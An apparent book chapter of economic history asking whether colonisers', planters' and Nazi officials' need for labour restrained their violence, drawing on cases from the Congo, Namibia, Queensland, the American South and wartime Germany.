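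## Colonial conquest in the Congo, South West Africa and Queensland

Estonian lords expected their families to live off the same villages for generations, which gave them some reason to keep their serfs alive. European colonisers in the late nineteenth century often had a shorter-term interest in the people they conquered. In the Congo Free State, King Leopold II of Belgium and his companies needed Africans to gather rubber. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, settlers wanted the Herero people's land, cattle and labour, but the general who fought the Herero wanted to annihilate them. In Queensland, in north-eastern Australia, settlers wanted land for sheep and cattle and only later came to rely on Aboriginal workers. The Congo's rulers needed local labour the most, but the Congo was not the safest of the three, so an elite's need for labour does not always restrain its violence.

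### Rubber quotas in the Congo

In 1885 the European powers accepted the Free State as Leopold's personal colony. It was expensive to hold, and he saw little chance of profit until the invention of the pneumatic tyre around 1890 raised demand for rubber, which grew wild in the north of the colony. Leopold declared all land and raw materials state property. In 1892 the state gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in two river basins. Leopold held a majority stake in both companies.

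Collecting rubber took almost no equipment or training, so output depended on how many people worked and for how long. According to Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, the companies' European agents counted the adult men in each village and ordered each to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks as a tax. The rubber came from a delicate vine, and men had to walk further as they used up the vines near home. In one area they spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest. Their villages also had to feed the company's staff.

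Each company post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 armed men lived in the surrounding villages. The companies recruited most of them from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to attack the villagers. Sentries flogged, burned or killed men who brought too little rubber, and held their relatives hostage until the men delivered the rest. In July 1902 one company was holding prisoner 44 chiefs from the villages around a single post. To stop soldiers wasting ammunition, the companies required them to turn in a human hand for every bullet they used. One witness, a child at the time, told British investigators that sentries had killed both parents "because of the rubber". Leopold's government objected to the violence in principle but encouraged it in practice, and sent soldiers when sentries met resistance.

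The companies needed rubber gatherers but could do without any one of them. A man who met his quota delivered about 104 kilograms a year. If a hundred men each brought in half their quota, the company would receive 5,200 kilograms a year. If sentries then killed ten of them and frightened the other ninety into meeting their quotas in full, it would receive 9,360 kilograms. Unlike Jamaican planters, who had bought the people they worked to death, the rubber companies had paid nothing to acquire their gatherers.

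Abir's contract ran for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, long enough to give the companies the stake in their subjects' future that Olson described. But their agents' pay depended on current rubber deliveries. The vines were also running out, and Asian rubber plantations would soon compete with the companies. By 1905 the companies had nearly exhausted the wild supply, and both left the following year. The episode fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's prediction that employers use more force when the price of their product rises.

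The companies also took away workers' alternatives to working for them. Villagers tried to escape, but the companies used their lists to keep people in place and held chiefs responsible for the quotas of men who left, much as Bohemian lords held whole villages responsible for missing serfs.

### How many people the Congo lost

Lowes and Montero repeat an estimate, made famous by Adam Hochschild, that about 10 million people, roughly half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Other estimates are below two million. Nobody took a census of the Congo until the 1920s, when officials put the population at about 10 million, so any figure for the loss depends on a guess about how many people lived there before. The country lost half its people if it started with 20 million, but only a sixth if it started with 12 million.

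The 10 million figure also covers the whole country, including regions without rubber companies, and years before and after the Free State existed. Most victims died of hunger or disease rather than bullets. Men who spent most of their time in the forest could not tend their fields, and sentries took the livestock. Hungry people caught diseases more easily, above all sleeping sickness, which was spreading across central Africa at the time. Historians can't say how many of the deaths the demand for rubber caused, though it clearly made hunger and disease worse.

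To measure the lasting damage, Lowes and Montero compared villages just inside the two concessions with villages just outside them. Europeans had drawn the boundaries along river basins they had barely explored, so villages on either side had similar rainfall, soil and exposure to disease. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people just inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling and were about 26 per cent less wealthy than people just outside. Women and children inside were also shorter for their age.

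River basins might differ from the land around them for other reasons, so Lowes and Montero repeated the comparison for the country's other major basins. The gaps at the concession borders were larger than those at the borders of most other basins. They also interviewed 520 people in a town near one concession border. Chiefs in villages inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. The companies had replaced or killed chiefs who would not enforce the quotas.

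Lowes and Montero did not measure deaths during the rubber years, so their results cannot settle the dispute over population losses. People just outside the concessions also lived under Leopold's rule, and many of them may have sold rubber too, but the traders there had no monopoly and fewer powers to use force. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether people fared better when their rulers needed their labour. It suggests that they did worse where an employer who needed their labour also controlled armed force and faced no competitors.

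### The annihilation order in South West Africa

The Herero revolted in January 1904 after disputes over land and water and years of legal discrimination. They killed about 150 settlers, according to *Letter from Samuel Maharero, Paramount Chief of the Herero People* (German History in Documents and Images). The colony's 766 soldiers could not put down the revolt, so Germany sent 14,000 more under Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha. In August he defeated the Herero at the Waterberg plateau. They fled into the Omaheke desert, where thousands died of thirst while German soldiers blocked the way back.

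On 2 October Trotha declared that the Herero were no longer German subjects. His soldiers would shoot Herero men found in the colony, and would drive away women and children or fire on them. *The great General of the Kaiser* traces the authentic text of this order to the Botswana National Archives, though some writers have denied that he issued it or have played it down. His journal, which The Namibian quotes, contradicts others' suggestion that he only meant to frighten the Herero. Within a day of issuing the order, he wrote that the governor and some old settlers wanted to negotiate because they saw the Herero as "necessary labour material" for the colony, but he thought the nation "should be annihilated".

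The governor, Theodor Leutwein, did not object to destroying the Herero as a political force, but in February 1904 he told Berlin that exterminating them would be an economic mistake because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and labourers. According to Wikipedia's *Herero and Namaqua genocide*, he later complained to the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, that Trotha was intruding on civilian authority and ruining any chance of a settlement. Major Ludwig von Estorff, whose cavalry had chased the Herero into the desert, asked Trotha to take the survivors back. He thought the army had punished them enough and that mercy would also save many of their cattle.

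Leutwein and the settlers who wanted Herero workers could not stop Trotha, because Leutwein had lost control of the war and the settlers did not command the troops. Trotha would lose nothing if the colony's farms had no labourers, so the restraint Olson described did not apply to him.

Berlin withdrew the order that December, after a public outcry in Germany, but by then most of the people the withdrawal might have saved were probably dead. Bülow had advised the Kaiser that extermination was unchristian, impractical, harmful to the colony's economy and damaging to Germany's reputation. The chief of the general staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, approved of Trotha's aim but doubted he could achieve it, and preferred to let the Herero surrender. The need for labour was therefore one reason among several, and no record shows whether it would have been enough alone.

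### Labour camps for the survivors

The army then put the surviving Herero in camps. It also imprisoned many of the Nama, a people in the south of the colony who had rebelled in October 1904. Prisoners, including women and children, built railways and harbours, and private firms could hire them. By the army's own count, 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners, or 45 per cent, had died by March 1907. Prisoners died of cold, hunger, disease and overwork, and the camp on Shark Island, off the southern coast, was especially deadly.

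The officials who had asked for Herero labour got prison labour that killed nearly half the workers. The army wanted to punish the prisoners as well as use them. It had no reason to keep them alive in the long term because, as with the leased convicts of the American South, nobody had paid to own them. In 1907 Estorff, by then the commander in the colony, moved the prisoners off Shark Island because he refused to let his officers act as hangmen, a moral reason unrelated to output.

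*Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)*, from German History in Documents and Images, puts the share of Herero killed at about 80 per cent, before the deaths in the camps. Another reference work, *General Lothar Von Trotha Extermination Order against the Herero*, gives nearly 90 per cent. Officials counted about 15,000 Herero in 1911, but estimates of the pre-war population range from about 40,000 to 100,000.

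| Herero before the war | Missing by 1911 | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 25,000 | 63% |
| 80,000 | 65,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85,000 | 85% |

Some of the missing had escaped to neighbouring British territory, so the table slightly overstates the deaths. The Nama numbered perhaps 20,000 before the war and lost about half their people.

Settlers now had the land but complained of the labour shortage that Leutwein had predicted. The colony coped by coercing the survivors and recruiting elsewhere. New rules in 1907 made Africans carry passes and forbade them to own land or cattle without the governor's permission, so most had to work for Europeans. When prospectors found diamonds in 1908, employers brought in workers from Ovamboland in the north, which the Germans had never conquered.

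### Settlers who wanted land

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe thought that settlers had a different relationship with native people from Europeans who came to exploit them. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) argues that settlers want the land, so they try to dissolve the societies living on it and build a new one in their place. He calls this a logic of elimination, and distinguishes it from genocide because settlers can also eliminate a people by expelling them, taking their children or absorbing the survivors. In the United States, slave owners became richer when enslaved women had children, whereas a growing Native American population obstructed settlers who wanted its land.

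Queensland, which became a separate colony in 1859, seems to fit this description. Settlers moved into the north from 1861 with large flocks and herds, and Aboriginal people resisted them. British law treated the land as the Crown's. Loos explains in *Invasion and Resistance* that this made Aboriginal resistance a crime, which settlers and police could punish as they chose. Squatters (large graziers) described their policy as "keeping the blacks out".

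The government's main armed force was the Native Police, groups of six to fifteen Aboriginal troopers under white officers. Like the Congo companies, the government recruited most of its men far from where they would serve, often by force. The Queensland Government's *Frontier wars* notes that many deserted. Officers called their attacks "dispersals". The Conversation's *Our mapping project shows how extensive frontier violence was in Queensland* reports that researchers have identified 165 of the force's camps and more than 2,500 violent incidents between 1623 and 1911, including attacks on livestock. Incidents peaked in 1866.

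Historians disagree sharply about how many people died in Queensland. Evans and Ørsted-Jensen (2014), in *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, estimated the killings from the number of Native Police camps, how long they lasted, how often patrols went out, and surviving records of clashes. Their work led to an estimate of about 41,000 deaths between 1859 and 1897, which assumed that camps lasted seven years on average. An article in The Conversation found that camps lasted thirteen years on average and suggested that the total could exceed 60,000.

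Finnane and Richards (2024), in *Speculating about genocide*, reject this method. They argue that it contains errors of counting and calculation, and that the surviving records are not a fair sample. For example, the patrols that left detailed records may have been the deadliest, in which case multiplying their death toll by thousands of patrols would inflate the total. The University of Newcastle's *New evidence reveals Aboriginal massacres committed on extensive scale* (2022) counted only individual massacres and found more than 10,000 Aboriginal deaths in over 400 of them across Australia. That count leaves out killings of only a few people and any massacre that left no evidence. The figure for Queensland remains uncertain, but on any of these estimates the government's own force helped to kill thousands of people.

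### When stations let Aboriginal people in

Queensland's settlers were short of labour when the killing was at its worst, but the shortage did not protect Aboriginal people, whom settlers regarded as enemies. Flocks on unfenced land needed many shepherds, and few white men would take such a lonely and dangerous job. In the far north in the 1860s, shepherds could demand 35 shillings a week, 75 per cent more than in the south of the colony. Thousands of Aboriginal people lived nearby, but most squatters drove them away instead of trying to hire them. Settlers who feared attack did not want them near the homestead, and Aboriginal people who still had their own land had little reason to herd someone else's sheep.

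A few squatters did try to hire Aboriginal people. Robert Christison, at Lammermoor station, made an agreement with the local people early on, kept the Native Police off his land and later employed Aboriginal shepherds all year round. Loos credits Christison's success largely to his concern for the local people, but notes that violence on neighbouring stations gave them a strong reason to keep the agreement.

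From 1868 other stations began to "let in" Aboriginal people. The first was Natal Downs, where a few years earlier twelve station workers and travellers had died in fighting within a few months. By May 1869 the practice had spread along the coast between Bowen and Townsville. Stations typically forbade Aboriginal people to spear cattle or burn the grass, and sometimes confined them to part of the station. Aboriginal people got protection, blankets and tools in return for shepherding, chopping wood and other jobs. William Chatfield, who owned Natal Downs, wrote in 1881 that he could not keep sheep there without them.

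The need for workers was only one reason for this change. Wool prices had fallen, a bank that financed much of the colony's borrowing had collapsed, and the government had withdrawn some Native Police detachments to save money. Squatters could no longer afford the fighting. The Aboriginal population had also fallen in many areas, and Chatfield estimated that by 1881 it was only a quarter of its 1861 size. Loos finds that humanitarian settlers could not end the violence until the balance of power had shifted. Settlers therefore welcomed Aboriginal workers mostly after violence and disease had left too few Aboriginal people to resist.

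Killings probably declined on stations that let Aboriginal people in, but nobody has reliable death figures for individual stations. Settlers still beat, shot and sometimes poisoned people who broke the terms they set. In the 1880s a Native Police detachment murdered a group near Irvinebank whom local colonists knew and considered harmless. The government put the officer and his men on trial, which angered many northerners. On Cape York Peninsula, where settlers were still taking land, more than forty police and volunteers attacked five Aboriginal camps in 1889 after one European was killed.

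### Fishing boats that needed divers

Queensland's fisheries needed Aboriginal labour from the start, so Loos's account of them offers a better test of Wolfe's contrast. Crews collecting pearl shell and bêche-de-mer (sea cucumber) had no use for Aboriginal land, but they needed many people to dive and to wade on the reefs. Many captains kidnapped workers, including women and children, or kept them after their agreed term ended. On one boat, the mate fired a revolver at divers to make them work and shot two Torres Strait Islanders who tried to escape.

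Pearl fishing became less brutal as its need for unskilled labour fell. Boats began to use diving suits in 1874, and 63 of the 109 boats had them by 1877. Each suit cost £200 to £250 with a pump. A boat with a suit needed fewer workers, but they had to be skilled and reliable, and Loos suggests that owners who had invested so much managed their crews more responsibly. Bêche-de-mer boats still depended on cheap, untrained labour and kept their bad reputation. When pearlers found new beds in shallow water, where untrained divers could work without suits, they treated Aboriginal people as callously as before.

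Both industries worked the same waters under the same weak government, so comparing them gives unusually good evidence that dependence on workers protects skilled workers better than easily replaced ones. But the skilled crews included many Japanese, Filipino and Malay men, whom captains could not kidnap as easily, so their treatment may have reflected their origins as well as their skills.

### Wolfe's critics

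Several historians think that Wolfe drew too sharp a line between taking land and exploiting labour. In *Born in the Cattle*, Ann McGrath showed how completely cattle stations in Australia's Northern Territory relied on Aboriginal men and women, many of whom used station work to stay on their own country. Robin Kelley objects that Wolfe's scheme leaves out South Africa, where settlers took the land and also put its former owners to work. Other critics point out that some settler colonies moved from eliminating people to exploiting them, as Queensland's squatters did when they let Aboriginal people onto their stations.

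Wolfe did not deny that settlers used native labour, but he wrote that they had not founded their colonies mainly for that purpose. His distinction helps to explain why Queensland's squatters began by expelling people and the rubber companies began by imposing quotas, but it is a poor guide to how many people would die. Leopold's companies came to exploit people and caused deaths on a scale that few settler colonies matched. In South West Africa, the demand for labour helped to end an extermination order, but it was then also a reason for setting up camps where nearly half the prisoners died. Aboriginal station workers were safer than people the Native Police were still hunting, but only if they were obedient as well as useful.

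Cattle stations continued to need Aboriginal workers into the 1960s, when many were still paid much less than white stockmen or nothing at all. In 1966 an Australian tribunal ruled that Aboriginal stockmen in the Northern Territory must receive equal pay from the end of 1968. Many owners then hired fewer of them and relied more on fences, trucks and helicopters, and some told the workers' families to leave. These families lost their homes and often access to their ancestral land. The owners now needed Aboriginal workers less than at any time since the 1860s, but nobody sent police to shoot them, as Queensland had done a century earlier.

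## The American South after the boll weevil

Like Australia's cattle owners, cotton planters in the American South came to need fewer workers, in their case because the boll weevil ruined the crop. This beetle lays its eggs inside cotton bolls, where its young destroy the fibre. It crossed from Mexico into Texas in 1892 and had spread to most of the cotton-growing South by the early 1920s. Wind and distance largely determined when it reached a county, and farmers could do little to stop it, so its arrival did not depend on how violent the county already was. Researchers can therefore treat its spread as something close to an experiment. They have found that after the weevil arrived, mobs killed fewer Black people but courts sent more to prison.

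### How planters held on to their workers

After slavery ended in 1865, planters still depended on Black labour. The historian Jonathon Booth quotes a Georgia Senate committee that asked, "How are we to control this free labor?" Part of the answer was sharecropping, in which a family farmed a landowner's plot with his tools and animals and gave him a large share of the crop. Few former slaves had any money, and white Southerners often used violence to stop them from buying land. In 1910, more than 93 per cent of Georgia's Black farmers were tenants, sharecroppers or wage workers, compared with 59 per cent of its white farmers, according to *The Political Economy of Incarceration in the Cotton South, 1910–1925* (Muller and Schrage, 2021).

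The law made it hard for workers to leave. A sharecropper's harvest belonged to the landlord until the landlord divided it, so a sharecropper who sold some of it early could go to prison for theft. Sheriffs could use vagrancy laws against people looking for a better employer, and other laws barred landowners from luring away one another's workers.

Planters also got workers through the courts. Georgia's judges could reduce many felonies to misdemeanours, which they could punish with a fine. A planter would pay a defendant's fine and force him to work off the debt, an arrangement called peonage. Court officials got part of their income from fines, so they had a reason to cooperate. A defendant who refused faced the chain gang, on which state prisoners built roads. In 1907 a federal investigator estimated that a third of planters with five to a hundred ploughs in Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi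 were holding workers in peonage. John Williams, a Georgia planter who feared prosecution for peonage, murdered or ordered the murder of eleven of the Black men he held.

Black men had gained the vote after the Civil War and might have used it to remove such judges and sheriffs. Southern states took the vote away with poll taxes and literacy tests, a process called disfranchisement. Mississippi did this in 1890, North Carolina in 1900 and Georgia in 1908.

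Lynching, in which a mob killed someone accused of a crime or of breaking racial rules, was the most extreme threat. Beck (2015), in *Judge Lynch Denied*, counts more than 3,800 victims in the South between 1877 and 1950, most of them Black. Workers who tried to leave also had reason to fear violence from their landlords.

### What officials did about the mobs

Lynching counts as state violence if officials took part in it or knowingly let it happen. Makovi, Hagen and Bearman (2016), in *The Course of Law*, used newspapers to find 1,277 occasions between 1882 and 1930 when white mobs set out to lynch Black people in Georgia, Mississippi and North Carolina. Someone, usually a sheriff or his deputies, tried to stop the mob in 55 per cent of cases overall, 80 per cent in North Carolina and 35 per cent in Mississippi. About a third of the attempted lynchings failed, often because a sheriff had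 moved the prisoner to a distant jail.

Some sheriffs colluded with mobs, and jailers who were reported as overpowered may have agreed to let the mob in. The figures therefore probably overstate how often officials resisted.

Officials were less likely to step in against a mob where Black people made up more of the population or when the alleged offence was minor. They stepped in more often after disfranchisement. Makovi and colleagues argue that white politicians encouraged mobs while fighting to disfranchise Black voters, but wanted to control violence themselves once they had won. James Vardaman told voters in 1903 that as a private citizen he would lead a lynch mob, but that as governor of Mississippi he would send troops to stop one. Early in 1904, as governor, he took a special train to Batesville and rescued Albert Baldwin, a Black man accused of murdering a railway engineer, whom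 a court sentenced to death that April.

Mobs formed more often in counties that depended heavily on cotton. But neither a county's dependence on cotton nor the price of cotton made a clear difference to whether officials intervened. If planters were protecting their workers from mobs, they do not seem to have done it by getting officials to intervene.

### Fewer lynchings after the weevil

Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020), in *When Coercive Economies Fail*, used difference-in-differences to compare counties before and after the weevil reached them. Because the pest did far more damage where farmers grew more cotton, they estimated

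lynchings in a year = *β* × (weevil present) × (share of farmland in cotton in 1890) + county effect + year effect.

The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes changes common to the whole South. The year effect matters because, by Beck's count, lynching had been declining since the mid-1890s, when the weevil had barely left southern Texas. The remaining term, *β*, measures how much more lynching changed in cotton counties than elsewhere once the weevil had arrived.

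The estimate of *β* is −0.157. The average county had a quarter of its farmland in cotton in 1890, so its lynchings fell by 0.25 × 0.157, or about 0.04 a year, which is one fewer every 25 years. This fall equals the average lynching rate for all counties over the whole period. It does not mean that lynching stopped, because that average includes the 1930s and 1940s, when lynching was rare.

Feigenbaum and colleagues also estimate that cotton acreage fell by roughly 10 percentage points in an average county. Their other estimates in the table are multiplied by a quarter in the same way. The right-hand column allows for the possibility that cotton counties were already on a different path from other counties.

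| Change in an average county | Basic estimate | Allowing cotton counties their own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Lynchings per year | −0.039 | −0.018 |
| Black share of the population (percentage points) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Black farmers who owned their farms (percentage points) | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Black children in work (percentage points) | −5.2 | −0.9 |

The estimated fall in lynching shrinks by about half but remains statistically significant. The estimated changes in child labour and farm ownership almost disappear. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have been under way for other reasons.

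Evidence on later decades is weaker, because Feigenbaum and colleagues had to compare different counties at a single date. In a county with a typical amount of cotton, each extra year of exposure to the weevil was associated with Black voter registration about half a percentage point higher before the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Ku Klux Klan membership was lower in the counties the weevil had hit hardest, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

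Black voters did not bring about the fall in lynching. The Democratic Party, which most white Southerners supported, generally strengthened its control of these counties, and the counties' members of Congress became more hostile to civil rights.

### More Black prisoners in Georgia

Muller and Schrage found an apparently opposite result in prison records from Georgia, where the weevil spread between 1915 and 1920. They compared 131 areas, mostly single counties, from 1910 to 1925. After the pest arrived, the rate at which Black Georgians entered prison for property crimes rose by 36 per cent. The increase was largest in the counties that had grown the most cotton and close to zero in those that had grown the least.

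Before the weevil, planters kept workers out of prison by vouching for them in court, paying their fines, or punishing thefts themselves, often violently. Georgia had ended convict leasing in 1908, so a man on a chain gang could not work for a cotton farmer. Once the harvest failed, planters had less reason to keep workers out of prison. In Hancock County, fines went from the most common sentence for property crimes in the five years before the weevil to the least common in the five years after.

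Hunger may also have driven people to steal. Muller and Schrage have no records of crime or peonage, so they cannot say how much each cause contributed. But prison admissions rose only for offences that a judge could punish with a fine, not for homicide or other crimes that carried a compulsory prison sentence. This fits the idea that planters had stopped paying the fines.

Muller argues more generally in *Exclusion and exploitation* that people who profit from workers try to keep them out of prison, while people who compete with them for jobs want them locked up. In Georgia in 1880, Black men in the cotton belt were the least likely to go to prison for property crimes, and those in cities and in counties where Black people had bought a lot of land were the most likely.

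This is good evidence for the protective claim, but the protection was harsh. A man whose fine a planter had paid was still a captive, so some of the rise in imprisonment replaced one kind of forced labour with another. Peonage may have faded because planters no longer needed force to get workers, just as the mine owner could dismiss his guards when hungry men were queuing for work.

### Lost value or fear of losing workers

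Feigenbaum and colleagues give two reasons why lynching might have fallen. The first is that violence had helped planters secure cheap cotton labour, and became less useful to them once cotton was failing. The second is that planters discouraged violence because it drove workers away. Tolnay and Beck argued in *Black Flight* (1990) that white elites had treated Black workers less harshly for the second reason. If they are right, planters' need for labour restrained violence, but only because workers could leave.

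The timing favours Tolnay and Beck's explanation. Cotton yields fell by about half within five years of the weevil's arrival, and the rise in Black imprisonment seems to have peaked around the second year, so planters' need for workers fell quickly. Lynching showed no clear fall for four years and dropped substantially only from the fifth. By then the Black population of heavily cotton-growing counties had fallen sharply, so planters who had started with too many workers may have had too few. But the delay does not settle the question, because a violent custom might also fade slowly after it stops being profitable.

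Migration is another reason Feigenbaum and colleagues favour the second explanation. They checked that lynching had not fallen because fewer potential victims remained. Most victims were men, but men and women left in similar numbers. The Black share of the population, 32 per cent on average, fell by only 1.4 points, far too little to explain the fall in lynching. But they have no direct evidence of planters restraining mobs.

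Cotton prices are further evidence that violence did not simply follow the value of the crop. Tolnay and Beck (1995), in *A Festival of Violence*, studied ten Southern states between 1882 and 1930 and found that lynching and the price of cotton moved in opposite directions. Christian (2017), in *Lynchings, labour, and cotton in the US south*, confirmed much of this with new data and methods, though he thinks a psychosexual explanation of lynching might complement the economic one. In an earlier summary with the same title, Christian (2014) estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in the world cotton price raised lynchings in a cotton county by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Lombardi and Mriziq, in *Saving lives one bale at a time*, similarly found that heavy May rain cut cotton yields and made a lynching more likely the following year.

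Christian believes that white labourers were trying to scare off Black competitors when work was scarce. In an earlier working paper, Christian found that counties with one standard deviation more lynchings lost 6.5 to 8 per cent more Black residents to migration, and that wages across the state were 1.2 per cent higher. On this account, lynching benefited white workers and hurt planters, who lost labour and had to pay more for the workers who remained.

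Differences in how widely the two shocks spread and how long they lasted might explain why a fall in the cotton price led to more lynching and the weevil to less, though nobody has tested this. A fall in the world price hit every cotton county at once, so a family gained little by moving to the next one. It was also usually temporary, which gave white workers a reason to fight for the jobs that would return. The weevil damaged some counties years before others and stayed, so families had a reason to move and, for a while, healthier cotton nearby.

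The Civil War provides another test, because it left some counties much shorter of labour than others. Confederate soldiers served with men from their own county, so a single battle could kill a large share of its young men. In a preliminary working paper, *The Strange Career of Jim Crow*, Larsen (2015) found that counties with a death rate ten percentage points higher had 24 to 33 per cent fewer lynchings between 1866 and 1900. This supports the idea that planters treated Black workers better where they were scarce. But the dead were white men who might otherwise have joined mobs, so their absence may explain part of the result. The benefit also did not last, as racially motivated murders were 55 per cent more likely in the same counties between 1950 and 1970.

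In Estonia, labour scarcity had made lords demand more work from serfs who could not leave. Black Southerners faced violence and unjust laws when they tried to move, but they had far better alternatives than the serfs did.

### The way north

Those options improved greatly during the First World War, because Northern factories needed workers and immigration to the United States had fallen by 75 per cent in 1915. Teaching American History's *The Negro Exodus from the South* estimates that about six million Black Southerners had left by 1970 in the Great Migration. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Lynching in America* argues that lynching drove much of this migration, so each killing could deprive planters of many more workers than the victim.

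Planters responded partly by treating workers better, but police in Georgia's cities also sometimes arrested Black people who were trying to go north. The police seem to have released most of them without prosecution.

The migration also makes the weevil's effect harder to isolate. Georgia's planters lost their crop in the same years that Northern employers were recruiting Black workers, so counties with many Black cotton workers might have lost people even without the weevil. The weevil had reached parts of Texas two decades earlier, when few Northern jobs were open to Black workers. If lynching fell there just as much, Northern jobs cannot have been the main restraint on lynching.

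Black Southerners who moved north still faced state violence. Muller finds that moving greatly increased their chance of imprisonment. The North had no planters to pay their fines, and white workers there, many of whom had relatives or countrymen in the police, saw them as rivals. The Black imprisonment rate rose faster in states where more migrants arrived.

Planters' need for Black workers collapsed for good after the Second World War. Machines harvested 5 per cent of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. The share of young Black men working in farming fell from almost a third in 1940 to less than 3 per cent in 1970. Imprisonment then rose earlier in the cotton states than in the rest of the country. Muller suspects that mechanisation contributed, as the weevil had in Georgia, but nobody has measured its effect directly. Southern politics had also changed by then, with Black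 Southerners winning back the vote in 1965.

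## German labour shortage and mass murder, 1941 to 1945

Nazi Germany killed millions of people who could have worked for it while its labour shortage was growing, whereas Southern planters let more of their workers go to prison once the boll weevil had ruined their cotton and they needed fewer workers. With so many German men in uniform, the Labour Ministry expected at least 800,000 vacant jobs at the end of 1941, even if the army had beaten the Soviet Union and sent its soldiers home by then. The government filled much of the shortage with forced labour. The historian Peter Hayes, in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced and Slave Labor in Nazi-Dominated Europe* (2004), estimates that about 13 million people did forced or slave labour for Germany.

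Forced labourers' chances of survival depended heavily on which group the Nazis assigned them to. Germany starved its Soviet prisoners of war before trying to keep the survivors alive as workers. It exploited the Jews of occupied Poland as workers and then murdered most of them, including many whom its factories needed.

### Planned famine in the east

German planners feared a shortage of food as much as a shortage of labour, because blockade and hunger had weakened Germany in the First World War. Before invading the Soviet Union in June 1941, they planned to seize Ukraine's surplus grain and cut off the cities and northern regions that relied on it, which they expected to kill about 30 million people. The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) describes the invasion in *Chartbook 453 22 June 1941* as the last great land grab of European colonialism. The planners were interested only in inhabitants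 who could work. A longer-term scheme, the Generalplan Ost, would have removed at least 31 million inhabitants from the east and settled at least 10 million Germans there.

German planners expected to win within months and get workers back from the army, so they did not think they were wasting labour that Germany needed. The army had too few men to seal off whole regions, and many townspeople survived by fleeing or buying food on the black market, which prisoners behind barbed wire could not do.

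### Soviet prisoners of war

By February 1942, roughly 2 million of the 3.4 million Soviet soldiers Germany had captured were dead, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Most died of hunger, cold or disease, and guards shot many who fell behind on marches.

Some of these deaths happened in Germany, where the army had brought prisoners specifically to work. According to the historian Rolf Keller, Hitler at first banned Soviet prisoners from German industry and farming because he feared Communist agitators. The Labour Ministry asked Hermann Göring, who directed the war economy, to get round the ban. By August 1941 about 200,000 prisoners had arrived, and Hitler allowed 120,000 of them to work. The camps were fenced fields without barracks, and the main meal was a watery soup. One district official reported that prisoners sent to drain marshes were eating grass. They did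 10 to 20 per cent as much work as the French prisoners before them. The official asked for bigger rations.

On 31 October 1941 Hitler ordered the extensive use of Soviet prisoners in the war economy and acknowledged that they would have to be fed properly. The army had already raised the rations of prisoners who worked and cut those of prisoners who did not. Its quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, said in November that prisoners who did not work would starve. Many could not work only because they were already starving, so the army was letting men die who might have been able to work if they had been better fed.

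The death rate peaked after Hitler's order. The Volkswagen factory gave its first 120 Soviet prisoners extra food for a few days and was satisfied with their work. Later arrivals were much weaker, and only 30 of the 835 men the factory had received by February 1942 were still working. Across Germany the number of Soviet prisoners at work fell from 225,000 in November to 150,000 in February, while the economy was short of well over a million workers. Of the half a million brought to Germany by then, between 220,000 and 250,000 died.

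New rules in March 1942 gave the war economy priority, and conditions for Soviet prisoners of war improved noticeably by June. The historian Christian Streit, who wrote the first major study of these prisoners, concluded that 3.3 million of 5.7 million died during the war, though some estimates are nearer 2.8 million. By Streit's figures, about 250,000 prisoners died each month until February 1942, and about 33,000 a month from then until the war ended.

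The need for workers cannot explain this change by itself, because it was already urgent when Hitler kept the prisoners out of German factories. But by late 1941 he could no longer expect German soldiers to return to their jobs soon. He gave the October order before the Soviet counter-attack outside Moscow in December, so he had already recognised the problem. The defeat there worsened the shortage and made it unlikely that the army would again capture prisoners by the million. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum links Hitler's approval of better treatment in January 1942 to the stalled war. Military failure therefore changed policy largely by making labour scarcer and prisoners harder to replace.

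Germany also had a purely military reason to treat Soviet prisoners better. Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied Soviet territories, complained in February 1942 that their treatment was making the Red Army fight harder. Deaths would have fallen somewhat under any policy, because spring came, the weakest men were already dead and the army had fewer prisoners to feed.

### Replacing the dead

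The government replaced the dead prisoners with civilians. In March 1942 Hitler put the Nazi official Fritz Sauckel in charge of foreign labour, and officials began rounding people up across the occupied east. By the summer of 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany. Soviet civilians lived in guarded barracks and wore a badge reading "OST" (east). The police could hang a Polish or Soviet man for having sex with a German woman. Most of these eastern workers survived the war, though they had far less food and freedom than workers from western Europe.

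Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, had wanted 375,000 Soviet prisoners for his own projects. The army transferred only about 30,000. Of 10,000 sent to Auschwitz in late 1941, 945 were alive the following March. On 26 January 1942 Himmler told the head of the camps to expect about 150,000 Jews instead, within four weeks.

### Ghettos that could have paid for themselves

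Germany had been forcing Poland's Jews into ghettos since 1940, intending to expel them later. Browning (2004), in *The Origins of the Final Solution*, describes how local officials disagreed about what to do in the meantime. He calls the two sides "attritionists", who were content to let the Jews die out, and "productionists", who wanted the ghettos to produce enough to support themselves.

The Warsaw ghetto, which held 445,000 people at its largest, was first run by attritionists. Waldemar Schön, who set it up, withheld food to make its inhabitants give up the wealth he thought they were hiding. His colleague Alexander Palfinger compared them to work animals, which an owner feeds according to their output. Economists working for Hans Frank, the governor of the General Government (the part of Poland that Germany occupied without annexing), replied that this wealth did not exist. They calculated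 that the ghetto could pay for a minimal diet if 60,000 people made goods for buyers outside. Frank sided with them in April 1941, and new managers took over in May.

Deaths still rose from about 1,000 in February to 5,560 in August. The new managers wanted more food for the ghetto, but Frank refused, saying he could hardly find more even for the Poles. Where employers gave their Jewish workers extra food, output rose sharply. In Łódź, the second-largest ghetto, the German manager Hans Biebow reported in 1942 that people were collapsing from hunger at work. The regional governor, Arthur Greiser, repeatedly refused to improve their rations.

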